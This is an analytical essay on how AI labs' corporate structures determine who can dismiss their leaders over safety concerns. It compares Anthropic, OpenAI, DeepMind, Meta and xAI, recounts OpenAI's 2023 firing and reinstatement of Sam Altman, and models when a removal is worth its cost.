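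Amodei would also have some influence over the Class A vote. He holds irrevocable proxies to vote the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

The founders were less secure before the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), common shareholders then elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board, and investors with preferred shares elected a third director, Yasmin Razavi. The founders' votes now decide that third seat too.

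### The vote to dismiss Dario Amodei

If the directors appointed by the trust decided that Amodei was taking reckless risks with a new model, they would need four of the board's seven votes to remove him under Delaware's default rules. Anthropic's charter or bylaws may require more.

The trust has sometimes had fewer than four directors on Anthropic's board. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave the trust's directors a majority. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and loops reports that his seat was still empty in early October.

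The table shows why an empty seat matters. It assumes that four directors make a quorum, all the trust's directors want to dismiss Amodei, and the other three directors, including Amodei, do not.

| Trust's directors | Who attends | Votes needed | Votes for dismissal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All seven directors | 4 | 4 | Amodei goes |
| 4 | Only the trust's four | 3 | 4 | Amodei goes |
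| 3 | All six directors | 4 | 3 | Amodei stays |
| 3 | Everyone except Amodei | 3 | 3 | Amodei goes |
| 3 | Only the trust's three | No quorum | – | Amodei stays |

Amodei has an obvious conflict of interest and might not attend. If he attended but abstained, he would still count as present, so three votes out of six would not be enough.

Before the listing, Anthropic's charter gave a chief executive who was also a director an extra vote to break ties, except where they had a conflict of interest. This rule would probably not affect a vote to dismiss Amodei. He would lose the extra vote because of his conflict, and he would not need it anyway, since a tied motion fails. If the listed company has kept the rule, it matters more in disputes that arise before any attempt to dismiss him. For example, if one seat were empty and the board split three to three on whether to delay a risky model, Amodei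 could cast the deciding vote.

A determined trust would fill the empty seat first, although appointing a director during a dispute might warn Amodei that it planned to remove him. Even with all four seats filled, the trust's directors would have to vote unanimously if the whole board attended, so one director who trusted Amodei's judgement or feared the consequences of dismissing him could save his job.

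Someone would also have to organise the vote without Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board. The obvious person is Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and Anthropic's lead independent director. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, so they would probably be the first directors to see evidence of recklessness. The trust appointed Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell.

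### What the founders could do next

If Amodei were dismissed, he could remain a director, because the trust can remove only the directors it elects. Removing him from the board would take a general shareholder vote, in which the founders have a majority. He would also keep his say in how the Class F share is voted as long as he remained a member of the founders' company.

However, the founders could not restore him through an ordinary board election, because even if they filled their three seats with allies, the trust's four directors could outvote them. At a company like Meta, a founder with a majority of votes can replace the whole board, so Anthropic's directors are much better protected in this respect.

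But the founders would need only one more vote. Nvidia's directors reinstated Huang after his resignation because they changed their minds, not because a shareholder vote forced them to. If one of the trust's four directors did the same, the board could reinstate Amodei by four votes to three. The trustees could try to prevent this by replacing the wavering director, but they would be under pressure too, and might instead replace the directors who had voted to dismiss him.

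The founders could also try to change the rules. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which Anthropic issues to staff other than the co-founders. These shares carry no claim on profits and give holders a vote on only a few specified matters.

Staff loyalty can have legal force at Anthropic because employees can vote to overrule the trust. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had no vote on Altman's dismissal and put pressure on the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders could ask employees to vote against the trust while keeping their jobs, which is much easier to ask. A board that dismissed Amodei over safety would therefore need to convince many of the staff that it was right. If it did, the founders could not overrule the trust this way.

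Such a vote might also be slow. Stokel-Walker describes changes to Anthropic's structure as very difficult because several groups have to agree. The founders would probably gain more from threatening a vote than from holding one, especially if the trustees thought that losing would permanently weaken the trust.

Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor. Staff who followed Amodei to a rival lab would therefore lose their votes at Anthropic. This may encourage his supporters to stay and vote, which would damage the company less than their leaving but make his dismissal harder to sustain.

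Some shareholders might go to court instead. The 2023 design let the company, and groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough, sue to enforce the trust agreement. The shareholders might claim that the trustees had neglected the company's commercial success. But the trust's purpose includes the responsible development of AI, so the trustees should be able to defend dismissing a leader if they had good evidence of danger.

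### How long Anthropic's arrangement lasts

The Class F share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. This limits what the founders can gain by resigning together. If the board dismissed Amodei and four other founders left with him, and all five also had to leave the founders' company, only two members would remain. The founders would then lose their majority about three months later.

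Dina reports that the founders can name confidential, ranked successors. If those successors count towards the minimum of three, the share could outlast the founders' careers.

When the share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to KSL. Shareholders will then elect only one group a year, so replacing most of the board will take at least two annual elections. They will also normally need cause to remove a director early. Companies once used this structure to resist hostile takeovers. At Anthropic, it would protect directors who dismissed a chief executive from angry shareholders, so a later chief executive would be easier to remove than Amodei is now.

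The Class T share has no end date, but the 2023 design allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this "a kind of failsafe". The required majority was to grow over time, as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. Fortune (2026) reported in June that investors could still end the trust in this way.

An investor revolt looks less likely since Anthropic's listing, and an alliance of founders and staff is now a greater threat to the trust than investors are. Zinner puts Amazon and Google's combined stake at 28% of Anthropic's stock, before counting the underwriters' extra shares, but both companies hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. The suppliers that bought shares alongside the public offering also received Class N shares.

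Anthropic's directors may also have fewer formal options short of dismissal than OpenAI's. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board could still order Amodei to hold a model back, because Delaware law puts directors in charge of a company's affairs. If he refused, the directors would have a much clearer reason to dismiss him than a general fear that he was reckless.

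### OpenAI's foundation and its two boards

No founder of OpenAI has special voting rights. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all of its directors, who can dismiss Altman. If they refuse to, the foundation can replace them. Investors such as Microsoft cannot vote for directors, so only the board or the foundation could reverse a dismissal.

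On paper, this makes Altman easier to remove than Amodei, because Altman has no equivalent of the Class F share and no group of employees can vote to overrule the foundation.

The foundation is a weaker check in practice because many of the same people sit on both boards. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, Altman was on both, and the only foundation director not on the company's board was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Directors who are unwilling to dismiss Altman as members of the company's board are unlikely to decide differently as members of the foundation's.

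Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But the overlap would help a board that did act, because the foundation would be unlikely to overrule a decision most of its own directors had just made.

OpenAI made several commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and could have opposed its restructuring. One requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. This should help directors defend removing a chief executive for safety reasons, even if doing so cost investors money. But Altman's supporters could argue that choosing a chief executive is a business decision and so isn't covered by the commitment.

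Another undertaking required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, became a foundation director in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Two independent directors can insist that the foundation discuss a concern about Altman that the company's board would rather avoid, though they cannot outvote the other directors.

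The Safety and Security Committee can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and halt a release, so a dispute about one model need not put Altman's job in question. But the committee could not dismiss him, even if he evaded its orders or kept information from it. Kolter has no vote on the company's board, so he would have to persuade either its directors or the rest of the foundation to act.

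The undertakings may change. Law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify them because its structure made it hard to go public at a good price. If investors gained a say in choosing directors, a board that dismissed a commercially successful leader would be more likely to be replaced.

### Labs inside larger companies

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, a division of Google, which is owned by Alphabet. Alphabet's chief executive can replace him like any other senior manager, without a shareholder vote. DeepMind's founders negotiated for years for more legal independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021.

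Hassabis could appeal to Alphabet's board, which can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. He could also appeal to Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who can replace the board because together they hold just over half of the votes. But this protects him only if the board or the co-founders choose to support him.

DeepMind therefore has the simplest removal procedure of the main labs, but this does not make removal on safety grounds likely. Alphabet's chief executive is also responsible for its profits, and no independent trust or nonprofit can force a decision for safety reasons. Alphabet could also dismiss a head of DeepMind for being too cautious.

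At Meta, Zuckerberg can replace whoever runs the company's AI work. Meta's directors can legally dismiss him, but he holds a majority of the votes and could replace them. He would not have to wait for the next annual meeting, because Meta's rules have let shareholders act by written consent while the high-vote shares carry a majority of the votes. His control has no time limit and does not depend on his remaining chief executive, but it would end if he sold or gave away enough of his high-vote shares.

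Musk has even more protection at SpaceX. Only holders of Class B shares can vote him out, and he holds most of those shares. Directors who thought he was running xAI recklessly could object, resign or try to persuade him, but they could not remove him. Changing the manager in charge of xAI would still leave Musk in control, because he can replace anyone he puts in that job.

| Lab | Who can dismiss the leader | Who can reverse it | When that ends |
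|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, on which the trust elects four of seven directors | The board itself, or founders and employees together by overruling the trust | The founders' vote lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them; the trust's power has no end date |
| OpenAI | The commercial company's board | That board, or the OpenAI Foundation by replacing it | No end date, but the attorneys general could agree to new terms |
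| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive | Alphabet's board, or Page and Brin by replacing it | Page and Brin's control ends when they lose their majority of votes |
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg, by replacing the board | When Zuckerberg loses his majority of votes |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Only Musk, through his Class B votes | Musk | When Musk loses his majority of Class B votes |

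## How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and nobody could outvote or replace them. They dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023, but by the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary. Its six directors were Altman, the president Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders who owned no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director without notice, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove him and Brockman from the board.

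### A decision made in secret

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before it seemed feasible. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his October 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He got one when several directors left in quick succession. The outside directors then asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

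Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed what she told him and did not check it with the other people involved. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and told Murati that evening that she would be interim chief executive. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that Murati phoned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. The directors wrote in the public announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples and said they expected "a seamless transition".

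### Pressure from every side

Brockman resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, then head of research, and a few other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. At first it publicly accepted the new leader. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), Nadella wrote on the Friday that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team". By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman. On Sunday night, when Altman had still not been reinstated, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new research team.

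Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, because it would have to match their pay and unvested shares. That is about $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, though senior people would presumably have received far more. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a higher figure of up to $29 billion, from Nadella's trial testimony. Nadella said in his deposition that he did not want to hire them, but that it would be worse if they all went to a competitor.

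Staff also had money at stake in a share sale. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The deal was in its final stages, but the buyers could still withdraw. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the buyers planned to purchase up to $1 billion of stock. If employees had sold that much, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. This could have given even employees with no strong feelings about Altman a reason to want him back. Once he returned, the sale resumed at the same valuation.

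Other investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board either. But South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported on the Monday that they were still trying to bring Altman back, even after he had accepted Microsoft's offer. OpenAI needed their money, so the directors could not ignore them indefinitely.

Murati, whom the board had chosen to succeed Altman, also turned against it. By Sunday she and other executives were pressing the directors to reinstate Altman and resign, according to Fortune (2023). Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours that night. Murati told him she was hoping Nadella could "help undo this".

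That Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, who would not defend the dismissal either. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), he wrote publicly that the board had handled it "very badly" and promised an independent investigation. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that he also threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing.

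### Why nearly everyone signed

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff told the board in a letter that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft. They said they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and the board appointed two new independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500 signatures, and the South China Morning Post later reported more than 700 out of roughly 770 employees. Field gives a final figure of more than 750.

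Each employee's best choice depended on what the others did, because a job at OpenAI would be worth much less if most of its researchers left. The more than 90% of staff who sided with Altman may therefore not all have been devoted to him.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a job at OpenAI is worth 100 points to an employee if everyone stays, and one point less for every 1% of colleagues who leave. An ordinary job elsewhere is worth 30, because the employee would have to give up shares. A job at Microsoft, with old colleagues and matching pay, is worth 80.

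| Colleagues expected to leave | Value of staying | Best choice without Microsoft's offer | Best choice with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | Stay | Stay |
| 30% | 70 | Stay | Leave |
| 60% | 40 | Stay | Leave |
| 80% | 20 | Leave | Leave |

Without Microsoft's offer, the employee leaves only if they expect more than 70% of colleagues to go, and the offer lowers that threshold to 20%. The employee still prefers OpenAI to Microsoft if nobody else is leaving, so the offer could not have caused a mass exit by itself. But it made it possible for a fairly small group of determined people to set off a much larger exit.

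Staff had good reason to expect others to leave. Several senior researchers had already gone, and on Sunday night dozens of employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, published by WIRED, described the posts as a signal that these employees were willing to follow Altman. Anyone reading the posts could see which colleagues might leave.

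Employees also risked much less by signing than by resigning, because nobody would have to leave if the threat worked, and signatories could still decide to stay if it failed. Each new name made the threat more believable and made it more awkward to be one of the few who had not signed, particularly if Altman came back. The number of signatures therefore overstates how many people would have left, and it is an even worse measure of how many trusted him. Murati, for example, was the first to sign even though she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman.

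Microsoft's decisions were part of the same spiral, because the growing likelihood of an exodus gave it more reason to offer jobs before a competitor did, and those offers made an exodus more likely. An exodus would also have ruined the share sale, so staff had another reason to want the dispute over quickly. They wrote in the letter that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, but they did not mention pay or shares, so it is unclear how much they knew about the $25 billion.

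Toner has said that staff heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's return with a new board or the destruction of the company, according to *OpenAI Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*. If so, employees who might have accepted a different chief executive had no reason to think they could get one. Before the board received the letter, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send it, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

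### What the directors gave up and what they kept

Murati's remark had some basis. Executives had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission of making sure that very advanced AI benefits everyone. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner answered that it would be consistent. A threat to destroy the company is weaker against directors who don't see its survival as the goal, but Toner's answer also did the directors great harm, because the staff quoted it in their letter.

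The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that they discussed it with Anthropic's leaders on a call over the weekend, and that Anthropic would have taken over the running of OpenAI. He opposed the idea and said that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner has denied this and his suggestion that she may have arranged the call. Both agree that the call took place, and the idea went no further.

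On Monday Sutskever signed the staff letter and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. That left three directors against one, so the board still had the votes to keep Altman out, but it had no one willing to run the company on those terms. Toner was also under personal pressure, and later said that a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic on her, as Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*.

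The directors used their remaining legal power to bargain, since Altman's side needed them to appoint their successors. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, who kept his seat although the staff had demanded that every director resign. Altman agreed to an investigation and did not get his own seat back until March 2024.

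Microsoft had some influence over the choice of directors, though it had no vote. In text messages with Altman, Nadella and Scott objected to candidates with ties to Google and Amazon. Nadella later testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it, GeekWire reports. He also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to Atkins. But Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's entire staff, which made it hard for the board to ignore.

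### Was it a dismissal over safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the previous directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about "product safety or security" or the pace of development. They had acted within their powers, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also found that they had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

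The full findings remain unpublished, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The investigators also reported to Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Musk's lawyers called Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, who testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

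Toner also describes the problem as one of trust, but her account is harder to separate from safety. She said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and "in some cases" lied outright, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, gives an example directly related to safety. Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

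Directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot believe what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews, even if they have no complaint about any particular product. In that sense the dismissal was partly about safety, although the directors did not claim that Altman was about to release something dangerous. It is therefore an imperfect precedent for a board that dismisses a leader over a specific danger it can describe.

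Altman disputes the accusation. He testified at the trial of Musk's suit in May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. He has said that the directors had discussed a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably had not emailed them about ChatGPT's launch. Murati supported the directors' complaint in recorded testimony, describing Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The case was about OpenAI's change into a profit-making business, so the trial did not settle who was right about the dismissal. The judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's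 *Live updates*.

### Microsoft's share price

Microsoft's share price is the closest thing to a market record of Altman's dismissal. It fell 1.7% on Friday 17 November and rose 2.1% on Monday to a record close of $377.44, according to CNN's *Microsoft stock hits all-time high after hiring former OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023). Jones (2023) calculated in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft* that the company's market value was up $63 billion at one point on Monday. That is almost three-quarters of the $86 billion at which the share sale valued OpenAI.

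These figures are very weak evidence of what Altman was worth to OpenAI. Microsoft was worth about $2.8 trillion, and its stake of just under half in OpenAI's commercial arm was worth at most about $43 billion. Even if OpenAI had lost a fifth of its value, Microsoft's shares would have fallen by only about 0.3% as a result. Trading in New York closed an hour after the board told Altman on Friday that he was dismissed, so most of that day's movement came before investors knew. Other technology shares also rose on Monday, including Nvidia's by 2.25%, according to NBC Philadelphia.

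Microsoft also stood to gain from OpenAI's trouble. On Monday investors thought it was hiring Altman and many of his researchers, so part of the rise may reflect their expected value to Microsoft. Nadella said at the time that Microsoft already had "all the IP rights and all the capability" it needed to carry on, according to The American Bazaar. With those, Microsoft could have done well even if OpenAI had collapsed.

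### Was he irremovable, or was the board unprepared?

One explanation is that OpenAI depended so heavily on Altman that no board could have removed him. The main witness for this view is Murati, who helped bring about the crisis and then helped end it. Robertson and colleagues report her testimony that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" after the dismissal. In June 2026 she said the company would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have “imploded” without Altman’s 2023 return, ex-CTO Mira Murati says* (2026). But The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports the same remark as a claim that OpenAI would have imploded without her own involvement.

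The other explanation is that the directors could have won but handled the dismissal badly. They gave staff no reasons that anyone could check. They chose Murati as successor the night before, without securing her support. Toner testified that Murati had told the board she would serve only if it could "legitimize" the decision, and that she never told her team how much her own complaints had contributed to it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would win and did not realize that her own choice would decide this.

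The directors had also not prepared staff or Microsoft for the dismissal. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella called the dismissal "amateurish" and said he never received a clear explanation. Mowshowitz, who is broadly sympathetic to the directors, writes in *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks* that they had "basically no explanation, no plan". He points out that they had talked for weeks without a leak, which was long enough to prepare a statement and ask the complaining executives to go on the record.

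The directors' best defence is that preparation was risky. Altman had many allies, so if the directors had consulted Microsoft or more of the staff, he would probably have found out and could have organised against them while he was still in charge. Some of the poor execution may therefore have been a result of the company's dependence on him. But the directors had no need to keep their reasons secret once Altman was out, and they could have made sure of Murati's support before they signed, since she already knew about the complaints.

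No comparable lab has carried out a well-prepared removal of its leader, which would be the best way to tell the two explanations apart. Nvidia's directors had a willing interim chief executive in November 2026 and still took Jensen Huang back. This is some evidence for dependence, although pressure from President Trump makes the comparison uncertain. OpenAI's later loss of other senior people does not help decide between the explanations, because Altman stayed.

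It would also help to know more about the weekend itself, especially when employees made up their minds. If enough researchers to cripple OpenAI had firmly decided to leave by Friday night, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, better preparation would probably not have saved the board. If most decided on Sunday or Monday, the directors' silence and Microsoft's offer probably mattered more. Scott's "whole horde" suggests that many decided early, but nobody has published a count. An anonymous survey from those days, or a record of how many people took steps to join Microsoft, would be better evidence than the signatures.

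An explanation alone might not have won over the executives. Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", and she still wanted him back. But her stated objection was that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and a more careful board could have avoided that objection.

Nadella's choice is the hardest to guess. He testified that Microsoft's first concern was whether fraud or other serious misconduct had led to the dismissal. A board with a documented case and a committed successor might have persuaded him to keep backing Murati, as he did in public on the first day. Without Microsoft's offer, far fewer employees would have had somewhere to go together. But the directors objected to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single proven offence, and Nadella might still have decided that Microsoft's $13 billion was safer with Altman.

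## When the cost of removal outweighs the gain in safety

OpenAI's directors caused a crisis by dismissing Sam Altman and achieved little, because he returned within days. A board considering removing a leader on safety grounds therefore has to estimate how likely the removal is to last, as well as what it would gain and lose.

Let B be the safety gain if the removal lasts, r the chance that someone reverses it, and C the cost of trying. Removal is worthwhile when:

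(1 − r)B > C

For example, if B is $100 billion and there is an even chance of reversal, the expected gain is $50 billion. The board should then try to remove the leader only if the attempt costs less than that.

B is the amount by which the successor would reduce the probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by the harm the catastrophe would do. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm and the successor would lower its probability by 5 percentage points, B is $500 billion. If the successor would run the lab in the same way, B is zero. Nobody can estimate these quantities with much confidence, and many people would object to putting a price on a disaster that might kill millions. But a board can still use the inequality to work out how large the gain in safety would have to be to justify removal.

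### A company worth $1 trillion

Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion. Shares fell by about 6% on average after the sudden deaths of young founders, and a fall of that size would cost the lab $60 billion. The highest estimate of how much value Nvidia would lose without Jensen Huang was 30%, which for the lab would be $300 billion. For each cost C, the table gives the smallest safety gain that would justify an attempt at removal, C ÷ (1 − r).

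| Chance of reversal | Gain needed if trying costs $60 billion | Gain needed if trying costs $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60 billion | $300 billion |
| 25% | $80 billion | $400 billion |
| 50% | $120 billion | $600 billion |
| 80% | $300 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 90% | $600 billion | $3 trillion |

A removal that costs little can be as hard to justify as a much more expensive one if it will probably be reversed. With an 80% chance of reversal, the 6% loss requires a gain in safety worth $300 billion, the same gain as a 30% loss with no chance of reversal. If a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, the successor would have to lower its probability by 3 percentage points in either case.

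The risk of reversal also tends to be higher when removal is costly, because investors and staff who expect to lose a great deal without the leader have more reason to demand the leader's return. The labs that depend most on one person are therefore likely to be near the bottom right of the table.

The inequality is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats all of C as lost even if the leader comes back. Nvidia's shares regained most of their losses on the day Huang returned. A better version divides C into T, the disruption that any attempt causes, and L, the loss of the leader's contribution, which the company suffers only if the leader stays away. It also adds D, the harm that a failed attempt does to safety:

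(1 − r)(B − L) > T + rD

Suppose the $300 billion consists of $50 billion of disruption and $250 billion of lasting loss, and the removal has an even chance of being reversed. If a failed attempt does not harm safety, removal is worthwhile when B exceeds $350 billion, compared with $600 billion in the table. If a failed attempt does $100 billion of harm to safety, the threshold rises to $450 billion.

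D was probably above zero at OpenAI, where three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats, and later directors could see this. But D can be negative if the leader returns to closer supervision, as Huang did at Nvidia.

### Dismissal compared with death

The 6% figure is based on leaders' deaths, so it may be too low for a dismissal. A dismissed leader can campaign to return, start a competitor or recruit former staff.

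John Schnatter, the founder of the American pizza chain Papa John's, lost his job as chief executive after publicly criticising the National Football League in November 2017. He resigned as chair the following July, when *Forbes* learned of inappropriate remarks he had made on a conference call. He owned almost 30% of the shares, and the board feared that he would try to take over the company. Hamdani and Kastiel report that the board adopted a poison pill, which makes it extremely expensive for a shareholder to buy more than a set amount of stock. The board also evicted him from his office at headquarters.

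A dismissal can also cost a company more than a death because of the executive's relationships. In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) consider an executive whose customers, suppliers and employees are more attached to the executive than to the company. These relationships let the executive demand very high pay. If the executive dies, the company probably keeps many of the relationships and no longer has to pay for them, so its value may rise. If the board fires the executive, those customers, suppliers and employees may leave as well.

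Suppose these relationships bring in $5 billion, and the company keeps $2 billion after paying the executive $3 billion. If the executive dies and the company keeps relationships worth $4 billion, it gains $2 billion, ignoring the successor's pay. If it fires the executive and loses all the relationships, it is $2 billion worse off. A board would therefore lose money by firing this executive, even though a study of deaths would suggest that shareholders were better off without the executive. Shleifer and Vishny give the real example of Steve Ross, the chief executive of Warner, whose friend Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with the company if Ross left.

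A board can prepare for a dismissal in ways it can't prepare for a sudden death. It can choose the date, agree terms with a successor and decide what to tell customers. Some evidence suggests that warning helps. Jenter and colleagues found no unusual changes in operating performance after deaths that followed an illness. They suggest that the illness may have allowed a smoother handover, though it may also have harmed the company. But the speed of succession mattered little after sudden deaths, so preparation may help less than a board would hope.

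Dismissing a popular founder would probably harm an AI lab more than the founder's death would, because loyal staff could leave with the founder. A board's preparations would help mainly by persuading those staff to stay. If a leader has few loyal staff and a capable deputy, a planned dismissal could easily do less harm than the leader's death.

### How leaders become costly to remove

Leaders can make themselves more costly to remove long before any dispute by investing in projects they can run better than any successor could. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, this can benefit the manager even when the projects lose the company money.

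Suppose a founder has the company spend $10 billion on a project that will earn $9 billion under the founder but only $5 billion under anyone else. The company loses $1 billion, and a founder who owns 2% of it loses $20 million. But once the company has spent the money, replacing the founder would cost it another $4 billion. If the founder can negotiate extra pay worth even 1% of that $4 billion, they receive $40 million, which leaves them $20 million ahead, and the company is less likely to replace them.

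In the model, G(I) is what a project of size I earns per unit of managerial ability, and p is the cost of each unit of investment. The manager's ability is a, the best replacement's is a′, and θ is the fraction of the company that the manager owns. The manager can turn a fraction k of any advantage over the replacement into pay. With the symbols changed to avoid confusion with the decision inequality, the manager keeps investing until:

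θ[aG′(I) − p] + (1 − θ)k(a − a′)G′(I) = 0

G′(I) is the extra return per unit of ability from investing slightly more. The first term is the effect on the value of the manager's own shares, and the second is the effect on the manager's pay. Shareholders would want investment to stop when aG′(I) equals p, where the first term is zero. The second term is still positive at that point, so the manager keeps investing, and a manager who owns less of the company invests further beyond it.

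An investment protects a manager from removal only if a successor cannot easily undo it. Shleifer and Vishny point out that a specialised factory that would sell at a large loss offers this protection, but hiring ordinary workers does not, because a successor can dismiss them. By the same reasoning, an AI lab's chips give its founder little protection, since any successor could use them or rent them out. A research programme that only the founder and a few allies understand would give much more.

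Unwritten promises can also protect a leader. If a manager promises valued employees good pay and promotion later without putting this in a contract, they may leave when the manager does because they cannot rely on a successor to keep the promises. Shleifer and Vishny therefore expect managers to leave too many agreements unwritten. At an AI lab, a leader might promise a team computing power for its research, or enough time to test a model before release. Staff who care about safety could depend on the leader because nobody else has promised them the same.

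Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge that it would be extremely difficult to disprove the simpler explanation that managers just do what they like. But the motive matters little to a board, because the dependence is the same either way. The cost of removal may also be rising while directors put off a decision to gather more evidence.

Even a leader who has done none of this can threaten to stop working. Hart and Moore's *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (1991, journal version 1994) starts from the fact that an entrepreneur cannot make a binding promise never to quit. If the entrepreneur quits, the investors can take over the equipment but not the entrepreneur's skills.

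In one of their examples, a project earns 10 in each period with the entrepreneur and nothing without them. The entrepreneur can credibly agree to work for 2 in the first period and pay the investor 8. But the same promise for the second period is worthless, because the entrepreneur can threaten to quit when that period starts and bargain for 5. Investors foresee this, so some profitable projects never get funding.

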